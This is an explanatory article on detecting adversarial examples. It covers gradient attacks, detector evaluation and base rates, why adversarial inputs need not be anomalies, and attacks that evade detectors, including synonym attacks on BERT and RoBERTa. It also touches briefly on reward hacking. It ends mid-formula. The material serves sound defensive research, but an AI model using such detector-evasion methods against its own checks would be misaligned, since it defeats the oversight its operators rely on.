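# Detecting adversarial examples: how it differs from anomaly detection, and how attacker knowledge and intent change the problem

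## Classifiers, perturbed inputs and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while its true class stays the same. In the standard case, changes to a photograph's pixels are too small to see but cause an image model to mislabel it. Detecting such inputs means flagging them before anyone acts on the model's output. The task partly resembles anomaly detection, the search for inputs that are improbable under the distribution of normal data, and some early detectors borrowed its methods. It differs because an attacker chooses an adversarial example to fool the model and may also choose it to evade the detector.

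### Scores and boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale image, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. For a phone app, they might record which system calls the app makes, with "malware" and "benign" as the labels.

Most classifiers compute a score for every label and predict the label with the highest score. In a neural network, the last layer produces one number per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. People usually read these as probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels of the training examples.

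Each possible image corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more per label, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. On the boundary, the two highest scores are equal. A small change can move a nearby point across the boundary and change its label.

Ordinary photographs can lie close to a classifier's decision boundary, even though a tiny change to a picture of a car does not change what the picture shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, the image network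 AlexNet labels every altered photograph an ostrich.

### How small is small

Whether a change preserves an input's true class is a human judgement that nobody can write down as a formula. Researchers instead measure the distance between the original and altered inputs, and allow the attacker any change up to a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Most papers use one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

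A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, the L-infinity distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If the attacker instead changes only one pixel, from black to white, both distances are 1. The single-pixel change is therefore the smaller of the two under L2, but ten times larger than the other under L-infinity. A claim that a system withstands attacks "up to ε" means little unless the reader knows which distance it uses.

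Both distances only approximate what the attacker has to preserve. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, describe the distance and its limit as a model of how close an image must stay to the original to fool a human observer. The approximation is poor for malware, where the attacker has to preserve the program's malicious behaviour, because a program can do the same thing even after many of its bytes change.

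### Following the gradient

Trying random changes is a poor way to find an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations crafted for two of their networks reduced accuracy to zero at roughly a sixteenth of the random noise's strength.

An attacker's small changes to an image can move a classifier's score much further than random changes of the same size, because the attacker chooses changes that all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a classifier separates 3s from 7s in 784-pixel images by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, with a positive total meaning "7". Every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and one image scores +2, giving "7" a probability of about 88%. If the pixels have room to move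 both ways, the attacker can darken each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and brighten each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together the 784 changes lower it by 3.92, to −1.92. The classifier now gives "3" a probability of about 87%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.14.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this accumulation of tiny aligned changes as the main reason why adversarial examples exist. Others have disputed the explanation, but the attack that came out of it works. A neural network has no single weight per pixel to consult, so the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if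 that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss goes down. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels so that the loss goes up:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss. With ε at 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple model that distinguishes 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of images. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, so a high probability doesn't show that an input is genuine.

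One big step is crude because the gradient describes the loss only near the image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the one-step method produced error rates of around 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget made little difference. The usual remedy is to take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and pull the image back whenever it goes outside the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as a simple refinement with better results.

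A second family of attacks drops the fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. The version that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used against detectors minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original. The second measures how far the score of the attacker's chosen label is below the highest score among the other labels. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The attack finds a good value by binary search. An attacker can also add further goals to the second term, such as evading a detector.

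All of this presumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which normally takes the model's parameters.

### Detectors and the option to reject

A detector accepts an input or rejects it as suspect, and may be separate from the classifier or part of it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, covers both cases by defining a detector as a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means "no classification". The system is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within the budget. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images that meet this condition. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would score perfectly.

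What a system can do after rejecting an input depends on the setting. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) considered semi-autonomous machines, which could hand control to a person. Xu and colleagues add the case of an online service, whose operator could identify the attacking client and block it. They also note that an attacker may fail many times before finding an input that works, and that a detector can reveal these failed attempts, which correct classification alone does not do.

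Most detectors compute a single number for how suspicious an input looks. Metzen and colleagues attached a small extra network to the classifier and trained it to output the probability that an image is adversarial. Xu and colleagues didn't train a new network. They ran the classifier on the original image and on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some blurring, then measured how much the two sets of scores differed. They reasoned that simplification should barely affect a genuine photograph but should remove much of a delicate perturbation.

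### Thresholds and error rates

To turn a suspicion score into a decision, the operator sets a threshold and rejects any input that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

A detector's detection rate and false positive rate have to be read together. Xu and colleagues reported that their detector caught 85% of attacks on two collections of colour photographs at a false positive rate of around 5%, for attacks that took no account of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner tested two other early detectors on small colour photographs, catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of the clean images too. Flagging 40% of all inputs at random would catch 40% of the attacks, so these detectors did only 30 percentage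 points better than chance.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve, AUROC, summarises it in one number. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that this area equals the probability that an adversarial example receives a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Their best detector reached 92.8% against a many-step attack on small colour photographs and 100% against the one-step method.

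### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector's true and false positive rates don't account for how often attacks occur, which in practice can matter more than anything else. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which attackers have crafted 100, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 90 of the attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs. Under 1% of the 10,089 alarms are real, and reviewers see about 111 false alarms for each attack caught.

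In general, if $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}$$

Catching more attacks hardly helps, because even with a perfect true positive rate only 100 of the service's 10,099 alarms would be real, still just under 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones, which one person could reasonably review. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that detect network break-ins and concluded that the false alarm rate is their limiting factor. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required rate may sometimes be too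 low to achieve.

This problem is easy to miss in laboratory results. On a collection with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, like the one Metzen and colleagues trained their detector on, the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would mean that about 99% of alarms were real. The problem is also easy to miss when results are reported as AUROC. A detector that ranks 1% of clean inputs above every attack and orders everything else perfectly has an AUROC of 99%, yet any threshold that catches even one attack also produces all 9,999 false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and they also report a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real.

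The harm a false alarm does depends on the application. It is only a nuisance if a user has to upload a photograph again, but it is dangerous if it makes a car stop on a motorway.

### Why researchers turned to detection

The first defences tried to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly. The most direct was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their true classes. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their network's error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, but an attacker can always use a different attack. Another method, defensive distillation, trained the network on another network's softened outputs and resisted existing attacks until a stronger one broke it. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and that this difficulty was why researchers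 had begun trying to detect them. They counted seven papers with ten detection schemes in about a year. Correct classification remained hard. In 2021, Tramèr put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at about 79%, even when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most four brightness levels out of 255.

Detecting adversarial examples cannot be harder than classifying them correctly at the same perturbation budget, because a classifier that labels every altered image correctly already meets the definition of a robust detector, one that never uses its reject option. Researchers hoped detection would be much easier, since a detector needs to establish only that something is wrong with an image, not what the image shows. Metzen and colleagues acknowledged that detection might intuitively seem harder, because people often cannot see the perturbations,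 and were surprised at how well their detector did.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial examples should be detectable in principle. They reasoned that because a model does well on data that resemble its training data but badly on adversarial examples, the latter must follow a different distribution. A statistical test that sees enough of them should therefore detect the difference, and in their experiments about 50 were often enough. Because such a test judges a batch and cannot identify individual adversarial inputs, they also retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. They acknowledged that they could try the idea only on existing attack algorithms.

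## Why an adversarial example need not be an anomaly

Whether a photograph is an anomaly depends on how probable it is among normal photographs, and no classifier comes into it. Whether it is an adversarial example does depend on the classifier, since the same altered photograph may fool one model and not another. Neither property implies the other, and all four combinations occur:

| | Adversarial example | Not an adversarial example |
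|---|---|---|
| **Anomalous** | A handwritten digit that a model misreads because an attacker scattered white specks over it | A photograph of a house number, sent to a model that sorts animals and vehicles |
| **Not anomalous** | A photograph of a cat with invisible changes that make the model answer "truck" but leave the image as probable as other cat photographs | An ordinary photograph of a cat that the model labels correctly |

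An anomaly detector should flag everything in the top row, while a detector of adversarial examples should flag everything in the left column. The two tasks share one cell, which holds inputs that are both anomalous and adversarial, so an anomaly detector defends only against attacks that fall in that cell.

The field's terms tend to obscure the fact that an adversarial example need not be an anomaly. The survey *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (2020) calls adversarial examples "intentional anomalies" because an attacker designs them against a particular model, whereas unintentional anomalies do not depend on the model. But it also lists as a difficulty that adversarial examples tend to pass for normal data, which does not fit the name well. *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues, 2024)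 defines an out-of-distribution input as one that comes from any distribution other than the training distribution. Attacked photographs could meet that definition as a group without any one of them being improbable. Similarly, a die loaded to land on six half the time has a different distribution from a fair die, but rolling a six is not unusual with either. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) arranges the ways an input can depart from the training data and places adversarial examples closest to normal data, closer than changes of style or setting.

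### A fixed alternative and one that reacts

Anomaly detection is a statistical test. Write $P$ for the distribution of normal inputs and $p$ for its density. The null hypothesis is that an input $x$ comes from $P$, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution $Q$. If $g$ is the detector and ⊥ means "reject", its two error measures are

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{x \sim P}[g(x) = \bot], \qquad \text{TPR} = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[g(x) = \bot]$$

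The engineer may know nothing about $Q$, which might describe a failing sensor or a disease no doctor has seen before. But $Q$ stays the same whatever detector the engineer installs. Replacing a hospital's detector does not change its patients' diseases, so a true positive rate measured on a fair sample of cases should hold for later cases too.

When $Q$ is known, the best test rejects inputs with a high ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ is the density of $Q$. When $Q$ is unknown, the usual choice is to reject inputs with low $p(x)$. This is equivalent to treating $q$ as constant, which assumes that anomalies are equally likely everywhere in the input space. That assumption is reasonable for faulty sensors but poor for attackers.

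An attacker chooses the input after the defender has built the system, and because of how the system behaves. Starting from an image $x$ with true class $y$, the attacker searches the set $B_\varepsilon(x)$ of images within the perturbation budget for one that the classifier $f$ gets wrong and the detector accepts. The detector is safe against this search with probability

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[\,g(x') = \bot \ \text{ for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y\,\big]$$

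The true positive rate was an average over a fixed distribution, whereas this formula contains a condition on every point in a set. Suppose the detector misses one in a million of the misclassified images around some photograph. If anomalies are drawn at random from those images, it catches 99.9999% of them, but an attacker who can find a missed image evades it every time.

Zero-knowledge attackers, who do not know that a detector exists, are an intermediate case. Their inputs depend on the classifier but not on the detector, so the defender again faces a fixed $Q$. Ordinary anomaly detection might work, depending on where these inputs fall relative to normal data.

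### An attack that raises the density

A small example shows that an attack can make an input more probable. Let normal inputs be points in 100 dimensions whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The density is highest at the centre and falls with distance from it:

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The true class of a point is the sign of its first coordinate, $x_1$. The classifier has learned to predict the sign of the score $s = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, which also depends on the irrelevant coordinate $x_2$.

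A point with $x_1 = 1.0$ and $x_2 = 0.25$ has a score of 0.8, so the classifier correctly predicts the positive class. The attacker moves the point one unit against the classifier's direction, subtracting 0.6 from $x_1$ and 0.8 from $x_2$. The new point has $x_1 = 0.4$, $x_2 = -0.55$ and a score of −0.2. Its true class is still positive, but the classifier now predicts the negative class. The move reduces $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ from 1.0625 to 0.4625 and leaves the other 98 coordinates unchanged, so the log density rises by 0.3, which makes the density about 35% higher at the adversarial example than at the original. A detector that used the exact density $p$ to reject improbable inputs would therefore reject the original before it rejected the adversarial example.

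The same result holds for a range of values. A step of length $\varepsilon$ against a positive score $s$ changes the log density by $\varepsilon s - \varepsilon^2/2$, which is positive when $\varepsilon$ is less than $2s$. The prediction flips when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $s$. Every step of length between $s$ and $2s$ therefore flips the prediction and raises the density, and the true class stays the same as long as $0.6\varepsilon$ is less than $x_1$.

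Rejecting inputs that are suspiciously close to the centre would be unlikely to catch this attack. In 100 dimensions nearly all normal points lie about 10 units from the centre, so a point near it would be very odd despite its high density. But the squared distance of a normal point from the centre averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the attack changed it by only 0.6.

Examining many attacks together would not always help either. If the attacker takes a step of exactly $2s$, the point lands at its mirror image on the other side of the decision boundary. The distribution of normal data is symmetric across that boundary, so the mirror images have exactly the same distribution. Some of these steps change the true class, so the results don't count as adversarial examples. The successful attacks have exactly the same distribution as the inputs that the classifier gets wrong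 without an attacker, which make up about 30% of all normal inputs. A detector that sees only the inputs could not tell these attacks from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, however many it collected.

This example favours the attacker because the classifier is bad and its decision boundary runs through the densest part of the data. A boundary between photographs of cats and photographs of trucks may instead run through a sparse region, in which case moving an image towards the boundary would lower the density around it. The example therefore shows that an adversarial example can avoid being an anomaly, but only measurement can show whether this happens with real images.

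### Three signals that failed on photographs

Carlini and Wagner made such measurements in 2017. They tested detectors with their own smallest-change attack, without adapting it to evade them. Three of the detectors looked for statistical differences between adversarial and natural images. The experiments used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs.

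Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector using principal component analysis, which re-expresses each image in new coordinates, ordered from the directions in which the training images vary most to those in which they vary least. They observed that adversarial examples have unusually large values in the last coordinates. Carlini and Wagner found the same on MNIST and traced it to the images' borders. MNIST's makers centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels along the edges are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these border pixels, and together they account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training set. The attack left small non-zero values in the border, so the altered digits were anomalies, but only because of the frame MNIST's makers had added. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked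 and natural images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's high scores on small colour photographs came from other attacks. Even on MNIST, an attacker could probably avoid detection by leaving the border alone.

Feinman and colleagues proposed estimating an input's likelihood from the network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its class scores. Their detector measures how close the input's numbers are to those of training images with the label the classifier predicts. If an attacker alters a cat image so that the network labels it a truck, the image should look unlike the training trucks. The detector worked on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its nearest adversarial example and found that the adversarial example had the higher likelihood 80% of the time. By this measure, an altered cat labeled as a truck usually resembled real trucks more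 closely than the original image resembled real cats.

The 80% figure shows that an attack can raise a photograph's estimated likelihood even when the attacker isn't trying to influence the estimate. It doesn't show that attacked photographs are more probable as photographs, though it is often the first result people cite for the claim that adversarial examples are not anomalies. Nobody knows the true density of photographs. Feinman and colleagues' score is an estimate computed from the internal values of the network that the attack is designed to fool. An attack that raises the "truck" score has to change those values, and it may well push them towards the values that real trucks produce.

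The third signal came from Grosse and colleagues, whose test judged whole batches of images. It compares two sets of samples using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which in its ideal form always reveals a difference between their distributions given enough data. To check whether the discrepancy exceeds what chance would produce, the test pools the two sets, shuffles them into two new ones many times, and compares the new discrepancies with the original. Grosse and colleagues had often needed only about 50 adversarial examples to detect a difference. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the test found no significant difference on 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 it found none even on the entire test set of 10,000.

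A test may find no difference because it is weak. Researchers use an approximate version of this test because the exact one takes too much computation, and in these experiments the attack had barely changed the images being compared. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of about 0.17, while two unrelated photographs of that size are many units apart. The spread of the data can hide such a small shift, as the spread of squared distances did in the 100-dimensional example. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification, and later work found modifications that help.

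### What remains of the statistical argument

Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from normal data, and their argument holds up better than their test did. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 91.5% of clean images, so the images it gets wrong include the other 8.5% and, by definition, every successful adversarial example. The two distributions therefore differ a great deal, and a detector that rejected exactly the misclassified images would catch every successful attack at a false positive rate of 8.5%.

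But a detector can reject exactly this set only if it can tell when the classifier is wrong, which requires knowing the right answer. The argument proves that a difference exists but doesn't give the defender an easier way to detect it. In particular, it doesn't imply that the misclassified images are improbable. In the 100-dimensional example, the classifier's mistakes lie in a wedge that starts at the centre of the data, where the density is highest.

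Grosse and colleagues' other detector adds an extra output class for adversarial examples and is trained on attacks, so it doesn't need to estimate how probable an input is. When Carlini and Wagner trained it on images from their own attack, it flagged 98.5% of new attacks on MNIST. The network had learned to recognise one known alternative to normal images, which is easier than recognising anything abnormal. Even with this easier task, it did poorly on CIFAR-10.

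### One score for both problems

The most ambitious attempt to treat the two problems as one came from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They took an already trained classifier and recorded the values $h(x)$ in one of its layers for every training image. For each class $c$ they computed the average $\mu_c$, and for all classes together a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the values vary around those averages. The score of a new input is

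$$M(x) = \max_c \, -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Unlike straight-line distance, Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal inputs hardly vary. Lee and colleagues computed one such score per layer, changed each input slightly to make normal and abnormal inputs easier to tell apart, and took a weighted sum of the scores across layers.

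With a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the method separated CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 99.1%. It separated clean CIFAR-10 images from images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack with an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier method. So attacks on photographs leave traces when the attacker ignores the detector. The failures of 2017 came from the choice of statistic as well as the nature of the attacks.

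The claim that a single score does both jobs needs qualifying, because Lee and colleagues tuned the score's layer weights separately for each job. They trained a small classifier on labelled examples of the inputs to be caught, such as house numbers or attacked images. When they instead trained the weights only on the one-step fast gradient sign attack, the AUROC fell only slightly for Carlini and Wagner's attack, to 93.9%, but dropped from 91.6% to 78.1% for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. Weights from the one-step attack also carried over unevenly to out-of-distribution images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the collection, the share of house numbers rejected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. Karunanayake and colleagues describe this kind of work as the same method with different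 parameters for each problem. The four attacks in Lee and colleagues' main experiments also targeted the classifier, not the score.

### Probable for the wrong class

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, argued for anomaly detection as a defence on different grounds. They pointed out that if the attacker supplies the image and is the only one to receive the answer, a correct label benefits nobody else, but the service's operator would still like to know about the attack. They also described more precisely what makes an attacked image odd. It should be "too atypical" of the class the network predicts and "too typical" of the class it started from.

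Their detector compares two opinions about the same pair of classes. One is the network's own probabilities for the predicted class and for the likeliest alternative. The other comes from a model of how the values in the network's hidden layers vary within each class of normal images. The suspicion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of disagreement between probability distributions:

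$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_{c} P_c \log \frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

Here $Q$ holds the network's two probabilities and $P$ holds those from the hidden-layer model, each pair rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the network gives "truck" 98% and "cat" 2%. If the hidden-layer model gives "truck" 97% and "cat" 3%, the score is about 0.002. If it gives "truck" 30% and "cat" 70%, the score is about 2.1.

This is a refined form of anomaly detection, since it needs no examples of attacks and doesn't require the attacked image to be improbable overall. Its final version, which uses small groups of hidden values from several layers, detected 81% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 12%. The best comparable result in Carlini and Wagner's own tests was 81% at a false positive rate of 28%, from a detector that Metzen and colleagues designed to be trained on attacks. The new rate is a clear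 improvement, but false alarms would still far outnumber real detections on any service where attacks are rare.

Such detectors partly pick up ordinary roughness in the image. Miller and colleagues added random noise to clean MNIST digits, with the same average and variance as the changes made by the fast gradient sign attack, and retrained everything on noisy data. The AUROC of a one-layer version fell from 99.2% to 87.0%, although combining two layers brought it to 95.7%. To detect an attack that turns a few dark pixels white, they simply counted the connected white regions, since a normal digit usually has only one, and reached an AUROC of 97%. Those attacked digits belong in the top left cell of the table, and any sensible anomaly detector should find them.

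Miller and colleagues also built an attack that used full knowledge of their detector, and reported that at most about 25% of attempts got past both classifier and detector. This doesn't show that the detector is hard to evade, because the attack struggled even against the undefended classifier. It went through the image pixel by pixel, trying a fixed step and keeping it if the result improved, instead of following the gradient. At one of its better settings, it fooled the classifier alone in fewer than 40% of attempts, while the standard attack had produced 9,920 misclassified images from the same collection's 10,000-image test set.

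### Where the two kinds of input diverge

The difference is easier to see in text because an attacker who swaps words for synonyms leaves behind ordinary words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, compared the two kinds of input inside the same classifiers. They used versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa that others had trained to sort film reviews by sentiment or news articles by topic. Their out-of-distribution inputs came from other collections, such as restaurant reviews. Their adversarial inputs came from four attacks that replace words with synonyms until the predicted label changes, altering fewer than a quarter of the words in each text.

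Chiang and Lee first compared the texts' vocabulary. Adversarial texts had nearly the same vocabulary profile as normal ones. Texts from other collections usually differed more, though film reviews could be closer to the average of the news training set than held-out news articles were. Chiang and Lee then fitted a Gaussian model to each of the classifier's 12 layers, much as Lee and colleagues had done for images, and measured how unusual each text looked at each layer. Out-of-distribution texts were already distinguishable at the first layer. Adversarial texts looked normal in the early layers, and detection improved sharply only from the tenth layer on. Chiang and Lee reported the same pattern for every combination of data and attack they tried.

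The pattern fits the distinction between the two problems. A restaurant review is an unusual input, whereas an adversarial film review is a normal input that the model responds to unusually. The same pattern doesn't hold for images, where Lee and colleagues found that early layers often gave better scores than the final one for both DeepFool's attacks and out-of-distribution photographs. A plausible reason is that changing pixels leaves a fine texture that natural photographs lack, while substituting a synonym leaves no such trace.

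Chiang and Lee also found that the classifier's highest probability was an excellent indicator of attacks, because it tended to be lower on adversarial texts. Their detection method first removes out-of-distribution texts using their hidden values, then uses this probability to separate adversarial texts from normal ones. The low probability is probably due more to the attacks they tested than to adversarial examples in general. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the text just across the decision boundary, where the probability is low. Carlini and Wagner's attack on images has a setting that controls how far past the boundary the result goes, so an attacker can choose whatever confidence seems least suspicious, though higher confidence usually requires a larger change.

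### Attacks on the anomaly detector itself

The anomalies discussed so far were not designed to evade a detector. But an attacker can alter a photograph of a house number so that a detector meant to reject it accepts it. The attacker crafts this input in the same way as an adversarial example, but follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classifier's loss. The input isn't strictly an adversarial example, because a model that sorts animals and vehicles has no correct label for a house number. An attacker can also make the detector reject legitimate inputs.

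Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tried both on a range of detectors. The attacker knew the detector's parameters and could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. CIFAR-10 served as normal data, and the authors averaged results over eight other image collections. One of the best detectors on unaltered images applied the Mahalanobis distance to the last hidden layer of a vision transformer, a type of image network, without Lee and colleagues' combination of layers. The table gives AUROC for that detector, for one that simply uses the same network's highest class probability, and for a new detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained to withstand attack:

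| Detector | No attack | Only abnormal images altered | Only normal images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Highest class probability | 97.5% | 17.2% | 44.8% | 0.2% |
| Detector trained on attacks | 94.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |

An AUROC of 0% means that practically every altered abnormal image received a more normal score than every altered CIFAR-10 image. This setting is the harshest because the attacker can alter both the normal and the abnormal images. Someone who wants the detector to accept an abnormal image controls only that image, so the column for abnormal images is more realistic. The Mahalanobis detector does no better than chance in that column.

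"Anomaly" can mean an input that is improbable under the true data distribution or one that a detector scores as improbable, and these attacks produce inputs that are anomalies only in the first sense. The altered house number is still a picture of a house number, which is improbable under any reasonable account of CIFAR-10, and the attack has changed only the detector's estimate. In the 100-dimensional example, the attack succeeded even though the detector used the true density. Here it succeeds because the detector has only a learned estimate of the density, and an attacker can follow the gradients of that estimate just as they can follow a classifier's.

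Several earlier defences appeared robust because their designers attacked the wrong component. Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-examined one that its designers had tested only with attacks on the classifier, which do not react to the detector. Its detection AUROC was 81.3% under such an attack but 54.4% under an attack on the detection score itself.

The detector in the last row was trained on attacked versions of both normal images and a set of unrelated photographs, with a second network generating further artificial outliers. It scores about five percentage points lower than the Mahalanobis detector on unaltered images but keeps much more of its performance under attack, though with CIFAR-100 as normal data its AUROC fell to 55.3% when the attacker altered both normal and outlying images. Karunanayake and colleagues, who surveyed this line of work in 2024, distinguish it from what they call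 unified robustness, which requires the classifier to give the same answer on every slightly altered input but requires the out-of-distribution detector to be right only on unaltered ones. A system could meet that definition and still accept an image of a house number that an attacker had altered to pass as normal.

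## What malicious intent adds and what it leaves out

Surveys often separate adversarial examples from other troublesome inputs by the intent behind them. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* uses the term "intentional anomalies", and Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish adversarial perturbations from changes of style and setting by their "malicious intent". Yet Karunanayake and colleagues' formal definition of an adversarial example doesn't mention intent. It requires only that the change stay within the perturbation budget and that the prediction differ, so an accidental smudge could qualify.

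"Malicious intent" combines three claims about an input:

- someone chose or altered it in view of how the system would respond, which makes it a crafted input;
- that person wanted the system to make an error;
- that person meant to harm somebody.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A job applicant who rewrites a CV until screening software passes it has chosen the input for its effect, but may believe it deserves to pass. A security tester wants the system to make an error but means no harm. A stalker who uploads a stranger's photograph to a face-search service means harm but wants the service to identify the person correctly.

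### Where taxonomies draw the line

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classifies failures for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintended ones, in which the system produces a formally correct but unsafe outcome. Microsoft changed its software development process to use this classification.

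Reward hacking, one of their unintended failures, involves a great deal of selection. A system that learns by trial and error earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Training tries many behaviours and reinforces those that score well, including any that do so only because the scoring rule is faulty, so it selects for exploiting the rule's errors without anyone intending it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also separates the failures of a single optimising system from those that involve an opponent, and notes that incentives that backfire can lead to both.

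Asking about intent is still useful because it helps engineers predict whether anyone will look for errors to exploit. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) divides robustness into resistance to malicious attacks and resistance to natural variation, such as sensor noise. In its example of a track-detection system, the developers may argue that attacks are irrelevant to the use case if a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain approves the argument. The plan still requires an analysis to look for unknown weaknesses in the model.

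### The argument from selection

The case for treating attacks differently from accidents runs as follows:

1. Attackers select inputs for their effect on the system.
2. When someone selects inputs for their effect, the frequencies of past inputs are a poor guide to future ones.
3. Tests that average over past inputs therefore don't bound the harm.

Only the first premise mentions attackers, and other people select inputs too. The second concerns probability and makes no reference to motive.

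Suppose screening software wrongly passes 1% of the CVs that unqualified applicants write. An unqualified applicant who overrates herself runs $k$ drafts through a copy of the software and submits one that passes. If $e$ is the error rate on ordinary drafts and the drafts succeed or fail independently, the chance that she obtains a wrong pass is

$$1 - (1-e)^k$$

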